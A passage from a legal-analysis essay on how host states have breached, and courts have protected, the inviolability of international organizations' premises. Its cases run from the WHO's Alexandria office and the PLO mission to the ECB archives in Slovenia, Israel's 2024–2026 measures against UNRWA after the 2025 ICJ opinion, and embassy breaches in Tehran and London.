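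Until Chile adopts such measures, ESO's best defense against its neighbors is land it controls. A 1966 agreement bars mining around La Silla without the head of state's permission, but it does not mention factories. For the Extremely Large Telescope, which ESO is building on Cerro Armazones near Paranal, Chile agreed in 2011 to transfer 18,900 hectares outright and lend another 36,200 for 50 years. ESO can refuse a factory on that land, but outside it, ESO depends on the Chilean authorities.

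## How courts and arbitrators have ruled, and what followed

ESO could have taken Chile to arbitration over INNA, but not to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), because Article 34 of the Court's Statute lets only states be parties to cases. The United States sued Iran there after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, but the IAEA could not sue Austria there if Austrian police occupied its headquarters.

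An organization and its host state usually have to try to settle a dispute by negotiation first. If that fails, they can go to arbitration, and organizations in the UN system can also seek an advisory opinion from the ICJ.

### Arbitration

Under Section 51 of the IAEA agreement, either the agency or Austria can go to arbitration once negotiation has failed. The section covers "any question affecting the headquarters seat", so the agency need not identify a clause that Austria has broken. If Austria suspects the agency of abusing an immunity, Section 48(b) requires it to consult the Director General and, if they cannot agree, to submit the question to the same arbitration. Suspicion of abuse therefore does not entitle the police to enter the premises.

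The tribunal is the same three-member panel that hears disputes over the agency's regulations. The ICJ's President can choose its chair only after six months have passed since both sides named their arbitrators, and Section 51 has no rule for a government that names nobody. The ICJ dealt with such a refusal in 1950, when Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania would not name their members of the commissions that their peace treaties required. It advised that they had to name them, but that the UN Secretary-General could not use his power to appoint a missing third member to get around their refusal. By the same reasoning, Austria would breach Section 51 if it ignored a request for arbitration, but it could still keep the tribunal from forming.

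The CERN Protocol closes this gap. Under Article 19, as the UK Government printed it, if one side has not taken steps to appoint an arbitrator within two months of a request, the other can ask the ICJ's President to do so. Article 17 also lets one state party take another to arbitration, so another member government can bring a case if the host has entered CERN's premises and the Director-General does not complain because of worries about work permits or electricity. The rule for choosing the chair is less carefully drafted. If the two arbitrators cannot agree on one, the President chooses "at the request of the members of the Tribunal", so the host's arbitrator might try to stall by refusing to join the request.

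Neither text sets a deadline for the award, and neither requires a host that has entered the premises to leave while the arbitrators deliberate. CERN's tribunal sets its own procedure and could perhaps order the host to leave in the meantime. The award is final under both texts.

The best-known awards under headquarters agreements are about tax. In 1990 a tribunal decided a dispute between Germany and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg. In 2003 another held that France could tax the pensions of retired officials of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, who lived in France. Neither tribunal had to consider a forced entry or a seizure, so there is little evidence of how arbitrators would treat one, or whether a host state that had taken such a step would appear at the hearing.

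### Who can ask for an advisory opinion

Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly and the Security Council ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question. The General Assembly can authorize other UN bodies and agencies to ask about matters within their work. The IAEA has this authorization, but CERN and ITER, which are outside the UN system, do not.

The head of an organization cannot make the request alone, because governments have to vote for it. A host with enough support among them can therefore block it. In a 1988 dispute with the United States, the UN Secretary-General could only report to the General Assembly that he had reached an impasse and leave the next step to its members.

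Section 30 of the General Convention, which Romania had refused and Malaysia had accepted, is the main treaty clause that makes such opinions binding. If the UN and a member state disagree about the Convention, the UN must request an opinion on the legal question, and both sides must accept the answer as "decisive". Section 30 also gives the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes between states about the Convention, so another member could sue a host that mistreated the UN, unless either state had opted out.

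The Court can answer quickly. It took 55 days in 1988, after accelerating its procedure, and seven months in 1980, when the question came from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency.

### Moving the WHO out of Alexandria

In the 1980 case, the WHO's members wanted to move its Eastern Mediterranean regional office out of Egypt, which wanted to keep it. The WHO had opened the office in Alexandria in 1949, taking over a health bureau that grew out of a board Egypt created in 1831. In September 1978 Egypt signed the Camp David accords with Israel, which angered other Arab governments. In May 1979 a regional sub-committee recommended moving the office out of Egypt, and a year later it proposed Amman, in Jordan.

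Section 37 of the WHO's 1951 agreement with Egypt let either side ask for a revision. If they could not agree within a year, either could end the agreement on two years' notice. Governments disagreed about whether moving the office counted as a revision. If it did, Egypt could expect about three years before the office left; otherwise general international law applied, and the notice it required was much less certain.

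On 20 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, asked the ICJ whether Section 37 applied. The WHO's legal director told the judges that the organization would not argue for either side, but Egypt, the United States and several Arab governments did.

The International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980) does not answer that question directly, because the judges decided that the real issue was on what conditions and in what manner the WHO could move the office. Nobody disputed that an organization may choose where its offices are. But the judges described the relationship between a host and an organization as essentially "a body of mutual obligations of co-operation and good faith", and found support in many other host agreements and in the general law on ending treaties. From this they derived duties to consult about the conditions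 of a move and to negotiate an orderly transfer if the WHO decided on one. Whichever side wanted the move also had to give reasonable notice, the length of which the judges left to the parties.

Twelve judges voted for this answer and one, Platon Morozov of the Soviet Union, voted against. He thought the Court should have refused to deal with what he saw as a political conflict over Camp David. He also objected, fairly, that his colleagues had replaced the WHO's questions with their own.

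Because the duties are mutual, they also protect an organization that its host wants to expel. A government that gave an organization a month to leave would breach these duties even if the agreement between them had no notice clause. But the duties only cover how an organization leaves, and don't give it a right to stay.

The opinion did not bind the WHO, which could still have moved the office after consulting Egypt and giving notice. It did not, and the law was probably not the main reason. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *W.H.O. Delays Actions on Arab Demands* reported from one assembly that the United States had warned it would consider leaving the WHO if the organization acted against Egypt. The agency's *W.H.O. Adopts Anti-Israel Resolution* describes another assembly, at which the Arab states failed to get the office moved and African governments were reportedly tiring of the campaign.

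The quarrel affected the office's work. A WHO report on a 1984 regional meeting describes the October 1983 meeting as the first in four years. By then Egypt had found the office extra rooms at the University of Alexandria, free of charge, and the WHO had opened an extension office in Amman. The main office stayed in Alexandria until 2000, when it moved to Cairo, according to WHO (2022). About a third of the locally recruited staff left rather than move, although the new site was also in Egypt and the government supported the move. More would probably have left in a hurried move to Jordan.

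### Closing the PLO's office by statute

Eight years later the United States tried to close an office that the UN wanted to keep open. In 1974 the General Assembly had invited the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to attend its sessions as an observer, and the PLO had set up a mission in New York. The mission's staff had no diplomatic immunity, and the inviolability of the UN headquarters did not cover the mission because it was outside the headquarters district. The UN relied on the part of its headquarters agreement that requires the United States to let people the UN has invited reach the headquarters and stay in the country for their work there.

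In December 1987 Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act, which made it illegal to run an office in the United States on the PLO's behalf or with its money. Congress added the Act to the State Department's funding law without committee hearings, and it was to take effect on 21 March 1988. The Secretary of State had already acknowledged that closing the PLO's mission to the UN would breach the headquarters agreement.

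In January 1988 the Secretary-General invoked Section 21 of the agreement, which provides for three arbitrators. The UN told the State Department its choice of arbitrator on 11 February, but the United States named nobody. Section 21 has the same weakness as the IAEA's Section 51: the ICJ's President can choose a third arbitrator but cannot fill the place of one whom a party fails to name. On 2 March the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the United States had to arbitrate. The Attorney General then concluded that the Act required him to close the mission whatever the headquarters agreement provided, and he asked a federal court in New York to order the closure.

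The United States told the International Court of Justice that arbitration would not be "appropriate or timely" while its own courts were considering the matter, and promised to leave the mission open until they ruled. In *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988), the court unanimously held that the United States had to arbitrate. It reasoned that a state can be in a dispute about a treaty without offering any legal defense of its conduct, and that five weeks of contacts had been enough to exhaust negotiation, given the American attitude. The court also found that Section 21 was meant to settle disputes without first going through the host's courts, and that a host could not escape it by relying on its own statute, because international law prevails over domestic law.

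This reasoning would help any organization whose host refused to discuss a breach. But the General Assembly had asked only about arbitration, so the Court did not decide whether closing the mission would be unlawful. Judge Shigeru Oda pointed out that the two sides already agreed it would be. He thought the real problem was whether a statute could override the treaty, which nobody had asked the Court to decide.

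The United States did not arbitrate, and the dispute ended in the New York court, where Judge Edmund Palmieri ruled on 29 June 1988. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* reprints his decision. He declined to defer to the ICJ's opinion and held that he had no power to send the government to arbitration, because how the country honored its treaties was a matter for the executive. But he refused to close the mission.

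Under American law, treaties and statutes have equal rank, and a later statute overrides a treaty only if the two are irreconcilable and Congress clearly meant it to. The government thought the Act's words "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary" were clear enough, but Palmieri disagreed. The Act mentioned neither the mission nor the headquarters agreement, while another part of the same legislation referred to "United States law (including any treaty)". The Act's supporters in Congress had generally argued that the agreement gave the PLO no right to an office, and none had claimed that the Act would override the agreement if it did give that right. He therefore read the Act as not applying to the mission. On 29 August the government announced that it would not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

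The UN got the result it wanted, but its protection was weak. Palmieri accepted that Congress could override the agreement by clear words, and he described how it had once overridden a treaty. In 1884 the Supreme Court read a law on Chinese immigration narrowly to keep it consistent with a treaty. Four years later Congress rewrote the law, and the Court then enforced it despite the treaty. One more sentence in the 1987 Act could have closed the PLO's office. The UN would then have been left with a right to arbitration that the United States was already refusing to honor, with no consequence beyond an embarrassing opinion.

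### Police at Slovenia's central bank

The European Union (EU) has a stronger system because its members must obey its court and can be fined if they don't. On 6 July 2016 Slovenian police searched the country's central bank, Banka Slovenije, while investigating the governor and other staff over the restructuring of a commercial bank in 2013. They took all of the governor's email and every electronic document from 2012 to 2014 on his office computer and laptop, whatever its subject.

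Many of those documents probably concerned the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. The governor sat on its governing council. EU law makes the ECB's archives inviolable, and Banka Slovenije objected on this ground, but the police continued without asking the ECB. The ECB sued the police and prosecutors in Slovenia. A court in Ljubljana found that they had not acted unlawfully, according to Central Banking's *Slovenian court rejects ECB lawsuit against authorities*.

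The European Commission, the EU's executive, then took the case to the EU's own court, as European Interest's *Commission refers Slovenia to Court of Justice* reported. In its *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted inviolability as protection against any unilateral interference by a member state. It ruled that the ECB's archives include documents about the ECB's work that a national central bank holds, so a file in Ljubljana can be inviolable although the ECB's seat is in Frankfurt.

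The Commission had the burden of proof but could not identify a single protected document among those the police had taken, which might have defeated its case. But the judges inferred from the number of documents and the governor's duties at the ECB that some of them must have been protected. The ruling helps other organizations whose files the police have removed, since they will often be unable to prove exactly what is missing. Zieliński (2025), in an analysis of the judgment, notes that the Court defined the archives broadly.

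Under the ruling, a prosecutor can still ask the ECB to release documents from its archives and, if it refuses, ask the EU's judges to order their release. Police can also seize a central bank's other documents without asking the ECB. This addresses the concern that inviolability could hide a crime, because judges independent of both sides make the final decision. The headquarters agreements of CERN and the IAEA leave that decision to arbitrators, who take longer to assemble.

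The Court also found that Slovenia had failed in its duty to cooperate after the search. The prosecutor-general had asked the ECB to suggest ways of recognizing its documents, but the authorities did not act on the suggestions. They also kept documents that they considered irrelevant to the investigation.

Slovenia complied with the ruling. Its justice ministry wanted to do so as soon as possible and warned that delay could lead to a fine, according to The Slovenia Times' *EU court rules Slovenia breached inviolability of ECB archives*. Verica Trstenjak, a former adviser to the EU court, thought a second judgment could cost the country up to €100 million. The police returned the material early in 2021, according to Banka Slovenije's *Bank recovery and resolution* (2022), and the two sides went through it together over several months.

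By then the authorities had held the governor's files for more than four years. They had taken steps to keep the files confidential, but returning them would not undo what anyone had learned from them. The ruling also harmed people outside the dispute. The 2013 rescue of Slovenia's banks had wiped out about €600 million in bonds and shares belonging to roughly 100,000 people, and an association of small shareholders complained that the judgment had put key evidence for their claims out of reach.

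### Why governments complied

Judges in a host state do not always protect an organization. Chilean judges sent the police to Paranal, and the court in Ljubljana sided with the police. In New York the judge protected the UN's guest, but only because Congress had drafted the statute loosely. The government obeyed him because its own constitution made his decision binding. Slovenia returned the documents because the EU's court could order a fine. Governments that have accepted a court's authority, and whose officials expect to keep dealing with it, tend to correct their breaches, though they may take years.

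These governments also had fairly little at stake. The State Department had agreed with the UN about the law from the beginning, and the Slovenian prosecutors wanted evidence about a bank rescue, not control of the ECB. A government that seized an expensive machine to use it would lose much more by obeying a ruling. It would probably also have considered the risk of losing in court before the seizure.

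No court or arbitrator has a force to carry out rulings of this kind. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to act if the loser does not comply, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request. The article covers only judgments in cases between states, so an organization cannot use it to enforce an advisory opinion, even one that Section 30 makes decisive. An arbitration award is no easier to enforce. The CERN Protocol lifts CERN's immunity from legal process when someone seeks to enforce an award against it, but has no matching rule for a state that loses. If a host ignored an award, CERN would have to rely on its other member states to put pressure on that government.

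## Israel's measures against UNRWA premises and the 2025 ICJ opinion

Israel has openly refused to follow an ICJ opinion on inviolability. In October 2024 its parliament banned UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, from working in East Jerusalem. A year later the Court advised that the agency's premises were inviolable. Israeli authorities then seized the agency's main compound in the city, demolished it, and took over the last of its facilities still operating there.

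### The 1967 letters

The General Assembly created UNRWA in December 1949 to help people displaced by the war over Israel's founding. Before October 2023 the agency ran almost 400 schools, more than 65 clinics and a hospital in Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem.

Israel captured these areas in the war of June 1967 and asked UNRWA to continue its work. In an exchange of letters on 14 June, it promised to protect the agency's staff, installations and property, subject to any rules military security required. The letters also recognized that the General Convention, which Israel had joined in 1949 without reservations, governed its relations with UNRWA. They formed a provisional agreement that would stay in force "until replaced or cancelled".

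Israel annexed East Jerusalem and regards it as part of its territory. The Security Council declared this claim "null and void" in 1980, and the UN treats the area as occupied. Israel and the UN therefore disagree about whether UNRWA's buildings there were in Israel.

### Israel's case against the agency

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other armed groups from Gaza attacked Israel, killing more than 1,200 people and abducting 251. Israel accused UNRWA employees of taking part. *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Sebutinde* (2025) sets out Israel's case to the ICJ. Israel named 12 employees who it said had joined the attack and said another 30 had helped. It checked a list of 12,521 UNRWA employees in Gaza against its own intelligence and concluded that at least 1,462 of them, about 12 percent, belonged to Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad or similar groups. It also said it had found command posts,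 weapons or hideouts in or next to at least 32 UNRWA facilities, and a Hamas server farm 18 meters under the agency's Gaza headquarters that ran on the agency's electricity.

Israel had complained to the UN about the misuse of UNRWA buildings since at least 2003. It argued that it could no longer trust the agency to be neutral, that its treaties on terrorism obliged it to act, and that other organizations could deliver the same aid.

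Some of this has independent support. UN investigators examined 19 employees, and the UN dismissed nine who might have been involved in the attack. The investigators found no evidence or insufficient evidence against the other ten. Sebutinde also quotes a former head of UNRWA, who said in 2004, "I'm sure that there are Hamas members on the UNRWA payroll". He did not see that as a crime, because not every member was a fighter.

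A separate review led by Catherine Colonna, a former French foreign minister, found that UNRWA had a more developed approach to neutrality than similar bodies but still had problems, such as staff expressing political views in public. Israel objected that neither inquiry had a mandate to address its main concerns. This objection has some merit, because neither inquiry tested the figure of 1,462. The ICJ later found the evidence insufficient to show that UNRWA as an organization lacked neutrality, which is a separate question from how many of its employees belonged to Hamas.

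### The laws of October 2024

On 28 October 2024 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed two laws. The first ended the 1967 exchange of letters and barred all Israeli public authorities from any contact with UNRWA or anyone acting for it. The second barred UNRWA from running an office, providing services or carrying out any activity within Israel's "sovereign territory", which in Israel's view includes East Jerusalem. On 3 November Israel informed the UN that it had withdrawn its request for UNRWA's help and considered the 1967 agreement terminated. On 24 January 2025 it gave the agency until 30 January, the day the laws took effect, to leave its premises in East Jerusalem.

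Neither law provided for seizing buildings, but the ban on contact with UNRWA made them hard to use. An Israeli police officer who took a call from the agency about intruders would have broken the law. Israel had expressly promised to protect UNRWA's installations in the 1967 letters, whereas the General Convention has no such clause. The ban also prevented officials from arranging visas or passes for the agency's staff. According to UNRWA, Israel expelled the agency's international staff from the West Bank and barred them from Gaza. The agency had already vacated its compound in Sheikh Jarrah, in East Jerusalem, when Israel seized it.

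### What the Court advised

In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the ICJ what obligations Israel had toward the UN, other organizations and other states working in the occupied territory. In its opinion of 22 October 2025, the Court did not rule on whether Israel had breached its obligations, because the Assembly had not asked that. But it wrote that Israel's conduct raised "serious concerns" and that Israel's two laws had directly obstructed UNRWA's work.

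#### Consent

In paragraph 184, the Court accepted Israel's argument that a host may withdraw its invitation for Israel's own territory, where the presence and activities of the UN are "subject to the consent of Israel". It relied partly on its 1980 opinion about the WHO's office in Egypt, which recognized states' sovereign power to decide whether to accept an organization's headquarters or regional office.

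The Court held that Israel could not decide unilaterally on UNRWA's presence in occupied territory "in the same way as in its own territory", because an occupying power has no sovereignty over the land it occupies. It treated East Jerusalem as occupied and described the two Israeli laws as a continued exercise of sovereign power there.

The Court held that Israel still had to respect the UN's immunities in the occupied territory, because a state that controls foreign land must respect them there too. Article 105 of the UN Charter grants these immunities "in the territory of each of its Members", but the Court read the phrase as a description of where states normally have jurisdiction rather than as a limit on where the immunities apply.

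#### Premises

The General Convention does not define "premises", so a state could argue that the word covers only offices. In paragraph 194 the Court adopted a functional test, under which a school, clinic or hospital counts as premises if its services are part of UNRWA's mandate. A vocational training center for young refugees is therefore as inviolable as the agency's headquarters.

The General Convention bans interference with UN property even by legislation, so Israel could not defend a seizure by citing a Knesset law that authorized it.

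#### Allegations of abuse

In paragraphs 211 to 215, the Court considered the argument that UNRWA's alleged links to Hamas justified limiting its immunities. It accepted that immunities "cannot be used as a shield" for activities outside the functions of UN staff, but said a member state has to pursue its suspicions through agreed procedures.

If Israel suspects a teacher of storing weapons in an UNRWA school, it must take the allegation to the UN and cooperate with UN internal investigators. It can then ask the Secretary-General to waive the teacher's immunity. If he refuses and Israel disagrees, the legal question goes to the ICJ under Section 30 of the General Convention. A member state has "no right unilaterally to revoke" the immunities of the UN or its personnel.

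The procedure relies heavily on the UN to investigate itself, and Israel had stopped trusting the UN. The last step also has little appeal for Israel, because the request for an opinion would normally have to pass the General Assembly, where most states oppose Israel's policy. But if an accusation were enough to end immunity, a government could make one whenever it wanted a building. Israel's accusations were serious and partly confirmed, but another host could do the same with invented ones.

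### The dissent and the critics

The Court advised, by ten votes to one, that Israel must cooperate with the UN and respect the immunities of the organization and its officials and the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's. Julia Sebutinde cast the only vote against on each point, but she agreed with the other judges that the Court should answer the Assembly's question and that Israel had to ensure essential supplies for the Palestinian population.

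She disagreed with the majority mainly about the source of UNRWA's immunities. She thought they came from the 1967 letters, which incorporated the General Convention, and that Israel could cancel the letters because they were provisional by their own terms. In 1949 the General Assembly had only "called on" governments to grant UNRWA immunities, which suggested to her that each host could set its own terms. The majority took the immunities to come directly from the Charter and the Convention, since UNRWA is part of the UN. The letters fit the majority's view better. In them Israel undertook to "recognize" that the Convention, to which it was already a party, governed its relationship with UNRWA, which would be an unusual way to create a new right that Israel could cancel.

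Sebutinde also argued that a host may always withdraw consent, citing Mali's withdrawal of consent to a UN peacekeeping mission in 2023, Burundi's expulsion of a WHO coronavirus team in 2020, and Ethiopia's expulsion of seven UN officials in 2021. She described no seizure of UN buildings in these cases. In Mali, the Security Council ended the mission and set a date for an orderly withdrawal. The precedents show that hosts can make UN staff leave, which the majority accepted for a state's own territory.

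Her third argument was that Israel's security concerns justified the ban. She thought a restriction could be lawful if it was necessary, proportionate and based on credible, verifiable evidence, and concluded that Israel's was lawful. But she wrote that the Court could not verify Israel's claims in advisory proceedings. She relied on Israel's unchallenged statement that its measures did not impede other aid organizations, while the majority recorded that Israel had restricted visas and permits for them too. Her opinion dates from October 2025, before Israel seized the compound, so it defends the ban on UNRWA's work but not the demolition of its buildings.

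Other critics thought the Court had done too little for UNRWA. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Protecting UNRWA* (2026), Wang Sijie, a law student at the London School of Economics, objects that the judges never decided whether Israel had validly ended the 1967 agreement. This matters because aid and staff bound for Gaza have to cross Israeli territory, where paragraph 184 lets Israel withhold consent. Wang argues that an agreement both sides relied on for more than fifty years was no longer provisional, and that a host can only request the end of a UN mission, not order it. The second claim is hard to reconcile with paragraph 184. Wang argues more persuasively that the General Convention applies with or without a separate host agreement, so ending the 1967 agreement would not have ended UNRWA's immunities.

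Wang also complains that the Court relied on procedure without explaining why a host cannot revoke immunities that the UN has abused. This is partly unfair because paragraph 215 expressly denies that right, but the judges gave few reasons for denying it. Judge Dire Tladi warned that suggesting Israel had any legal right to decide on the UN's presence in the occupied territory would lend legitimacy to an occupation that the Court had found unlawful. The phrase "in the same way as in its own territory" does allow that reading, because it can mean that Israel has a lesser right to decide rather than none.

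### What Israel did after the opinion

The General Assembly endorsed the opinion on 12 December 2025 by 139 votes to 12, with 19 abstentions, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Resolution Endorsing ICJ Opinion on Israel’s Obligations, Including Cooperation with UNRWA* (2025). That month, Israeli authorities seized the Sheikh Jarrah compound, and the Knesset amended its law to ban supplying electricity and water to UNRWA facilities.

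On 12 January 2026 Israeli authorities entered UNRWA's Jerusalem Health Centre and ordered it to close temporarily. The centre treated hundreds of refugees every day and was the only source of primary care for most of them, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026). UNRWA had also learned that utility companies would soon stop supplying several of its buildings. The General Convention has no clause on utilities like Section 12 of the IAEA's agreement with Austria, so the UN had to rely on the broader ban on interference.

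#### The demolition at Sheikh Jarrah

Later that month Israeli authorities sent bulldozers into the compound. According to the United Nations' *‘Occupation Must End’, Secretary-General Demands at Opening of Palestinian Rights Committee Session*, Michael Contet, director of UNRWA's New York office, described the destruction as almost total.

Israel's foreign ministry maintained that the compound had no immunity, mainly because the state owned the site and UNRWA had stopped using it long before (Balkanweb, *Israeli Foreign Ministry declares confiscation of UNRWA building complex in Jerusalem legal*). It added that it was applying existing legislation and had not adopted a new policy.

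Philippe Lazzarini, then head of UNRWA, replied that the agency had leased the land from Jordan since 1952 and that the property had never been transferred, according to Middle East Monitor's *UNRWA denies Israeli ownership claims over East Jerusalem compound* (2026). Even if Israel owned the land, it would not have been entitled to enter, because inviolability does not depend on ownership.

The argument from vacancy is better, because the Court's test for premises depends on what a facility is used for, and an empty building is not in use. But UNRWA had left because Israel ordered it to. If a host could remove an organization's staff and then treat the empty building as unprotected, it could get around inviolability at any site by denying visas until the staff were gone. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, insisted that the compound "remains United Nations premises", according to the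 United Nations' *Condemning in ‘Strongest Terms’ Demolition of UN Palestine Refugee Agency Sheikh Jarrah* (2026).

In May 2026 Israel decided to put military facilities on the site. UN Geneva's *Guterres condemns Israeli move to militarise seized compound in occupied East Jerusalem* reports that Guterres called this "wholly unacceptable" and again asked for the compound back. A government would find it much harder to return a military base than an empty office.

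#### The Kalandia Training Centre

UNRWA's last working facility in East Jerusalem was a vocational school at Kalandia, on the northern edge of the city, where 350 young men learned trades such as plumbing and vehicle maintenance. On 23 January 2026 the agency warned that Israel might expropriate the land and close the school within days, according to The Sun Malaysia's *West Bank education centre could close in days* (2026). In June Israel planned an educational complex on the site, which the Palestinian Authority denounced. Israel seized the site seven months after the agency's warning.

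Israeli forces had already raided the school at least twice. During one raid they gathered and confined staff and students, according to the Humanitarian Country Team's *UN and NGOs jointly decry recurrent Israeli incursions into Kalandia Training Centre*.

On 25 August 2026, Israeli forces took over the UNRWA site. The purpose, according to a Telegram announcement quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), was "to implement the law and remove UNRWA from the site". A later post showed an Israeli flag above the entrance with the caption "UNRWA in our hands." The International Bar Association's human rights institute, IBAHRI (2026), cited reports that the forces had shot and injured at least five Palestinians, including a child.

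The Israeli foreign ministry announced that the city had begun work on an educational and community complex for thousands of Arab residents. It said that UNRWA had no property rights to the plot and had walled it off for decades, according to Gulf News' *Israel has repeatedly accused UNRWA of providing cover for Hamas militants*. When critics protested, the ministry called UNRWA "a breeding ground for terrorism" and claimed, citing the inspector general of the American aid agency USAID, that more than 100 UNRWA employees had taken part in the 7 October attack (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). That is far more than the 12 Israel named in 2024, and more than the UN's inquiry found. Even if the new figure is right, the Court's answer would be the same, because evidence against employees is a reason to prosecute them after a waiver of immunity, not to take a school.

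Alakbarov (2026) condemned the seizure the same day in *Statement by the United Nations Special Coordinator* and cited the ICJ's opinion. Poland's foreign ministry did so three days later, but neither statement had any practical effect.

### The threat to return to the Court

On 8 January 2026 Guterres wrote to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that he could take the matter to the ICJ unless Israel repealed its laws and returned what it had seized. Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, responded, "We are not fazed by the Secretary-General's threats," and accused Guterres of defending an organization "marred by terrorism" (Nichols 2026, *UN chief warns he could refer Israel to world court*). There is no sign in news reports of a request to the Court by December 2026.

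A second request, under Section 30 of the General Convention, could ask directly whether taking the Sheikh Jarrah compound was lawful. The General Assembly made its 2024 request under its general power to seek advice, and it asked about Israel's obligations but not whether Israel had broken them. The answer to a Section 30 request would be decisive for both the UN and Israel, since Israel joined the Convention without a reservation. For the same reason, another state that had accepted Section 30 could sue Israel.

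Slovenia and the United States had little to lose by complying, but Israel had strong reasons to resist any ruling. If Israel returned the compounds because the Court had called East Jerusalem occupied, it would concede that its own law does not govern a part of the city it claims as its territory. It would also restore an agency that it accuses of helping in the deadliest attack in Israel's history. The 139 governments that endorsed the opinion did not attach serious enough consequences to refusal to outweigh these reasons.

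The law still had some effects. Israel gave notice and deadlines before it acted, so UNRWA could leave its headquarters before the authorities entered. The UN also has a clear legal basis for demanding its buildings back, which could matter if a later Israeli government wanted to settle the dispute. But such a claim cannot restore demolished buildings or let students finish their courses.

The case shows that a government with enough at stake can defy a ten-to-one ICJ opinion within weeks, and that a large majority in the General Assembly may be unable to stop it. It cannot show how often hosts would defy the court, because it is an extreme case that combines a war, an occupation and proven grounds for dismissing some of the agency's staff.

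### Why the opinion helps less against an ordinary host

Austria, Switzerland and France are sovereign over the land where the IAEA, CERN and ITER have their premises, so paragraph 184 favors these governments. Israel's argument about consent failed because the buildings were in occupied territory. A host with sovereignty over the land would win that argument unless it had promised more in a treaty.

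If the Swiss parliament copied the Israeli laws and ordered CERN to leave within three months, Switzerland would breach its 1955 agreement, which requires two years' notice. Swiss police would have to stay out until the notice expired. After that, Switzerland could insist that CERN leave and cite the 2025 opinion in support. Austria would be in breach whenever it passed such a law against the IAEA, because the IAEA's agreement gives the government no right to withdraw. An organization's protection against expulsion depends on whether and when its own agreement lets the host state withdraw, and the opinion adds very little to that protection.

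The Court did not consider what happens to the buildings once a host has validly ended its consent. The 1980 opinion on the WHO suggests that the host and the organization would have to negotiate an orderly transfer, but it does not establish how long the buildings would remain inviolable during the negotiations.

The rest of the opinion is more useful to other organizations, because the test for premises and the ban on revoking immunities unilaterally do not depend on occupation. A UN agency in Paris or Nairobi could rely on both. CERN, the IAEA and ITER could cite them only by analogy, because the Court was interpreting the General Convention and stated that its finding did not affect the immunities of other organizations.

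CERN would have the most trouble relying on the analogy with UNRWA. The General Convention has no security clause, so Israel had none to cite when it argued that its safety came first. Switzerland could cite Article 26, the security clause in its agreement with CERN.

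## What breaches of embassies show

The treaty on embassies contains about as strict a ban on entry as governments have ever accepted. It has no emergency clause and no security clause like the one in CERN's agreement with Switzerland. Embassies have also existed for much longer than international organizations, so there are more breaches to study, and their consequences are clearer.

### Article 22 and reciprocity

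The main rule is Article 22 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), cited here from the Centre for International Law's unofficial text. The host state's agents may not enter the premises of a diplomatic mission without the consent of its head. The host also has a "special duty" to protect the premises against intrusion and damage. The building, its furnishings and the mission's vehicles are immune from search and requisition.

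Denza (2009), in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introduction written for the UN, explains that the host state may not enter an embassy without consent, even in an emergency or after the mission has abused its status. If an embassy catches fire and the ambassador refuses help, firefighters may not enter. Consulates, which mostly handle passports, visas and trade, have less protection. Article 31 of the 1963 treaty on consular relations lets the host state assume consent in a fire or similar disaster, and expropriate a consulate for defense or public utility if it pays compensation.

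The stricter rule for embassies has a practical basis. When the American embassy in Moscow caught fire in August 1977, Soviet firefighters went in, and American officials suspected that some of them were KGB officers.

A host that objects to what an embassy is doing can expel any diplomat without giving a reason, or break off relations and send the whole mission home. Under Article 45, it must then "respect and protect" the empty building.

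Reciprocity is the usual explanation for why governments obey these rules. Every state sends and receives diplomats, and Denza describes a state's own envoys abroad as "in a sense hostages" who may suffer if it breaks the rules at home. A government thinking of searching a foreign embassy therefore has to consider its own embassy in the other country's capital. The other government can retaliate without breaking the law, by expelling diplomats or making their lives difficult in small ways. Denza credits reciprocity, along with the long stability of the rules, for the high degree of compliance. But the threat is weak if the host has no mission in the other capital, or no longer cares what happens to it.

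### Tehran, 1979

On 4 November 1979 several hundred militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. They wanted the United States to hand over the deposed Shah, who was in New York for medical treatment. Iranian security forces did nothing, although in February they had quickly helped to clear out an earlier group of attackers. On 17 November Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, announced that the occupation would continue until the United States returned the Shah.

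The ICJ ruled in May 1980 that the militants were not acting for the state when they broke into the US embassy in Tehran, so Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. Once Khomeini had approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, the occupation became an act of Iran itself. The same reasoning would apply to a host state that let a crowd occupy an international laboratory and then kept the building.

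Iran did not appear in court, but it had written to the judges that the hostages were a marginal part of a much larger problem, decades of American interference in Iran. The Court answered that Iran could have expelled the diplomats or broken off relations, the remedies diplomatic law already provides for such abuses. It ordered Iran to free the hostages, return the embassy and pay reparation.

Iran held 52 of the hostages until 20 January 1981, 444 days after the seizure, and released them under a deal that Algeria brokered. According to Denza, the judgment greatly helped the United States keep international support and secure the release. Money probably mattered more, because the United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets ten days after the seizure, and from September 1980 Iran needed funds for its war with Iraq. The deal unfroze much of the money, and the United States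 withdrew its claim for reparation.

### London, 1984

On 17 April 1984 someone inside the Libyan mission in London fired on a demonstration in the street and killed Yvonne Fletcher, a police officer. Police surrounded the building but did not go in. Britain broke off relations five days later and gave the Libyans until the end of the month to leave. Denza writes that everyone inside left England "under the shield of immunity". The police searched the building after the deadline, when Britain considered it no longer inviolable.

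Libyan forces had surrounded the British embassy in Tripoli, and thousands of British citizens were working in Libya. Concern for its people there led Britain to let a murder suspect go home, as the theory of reciprocity predicts.

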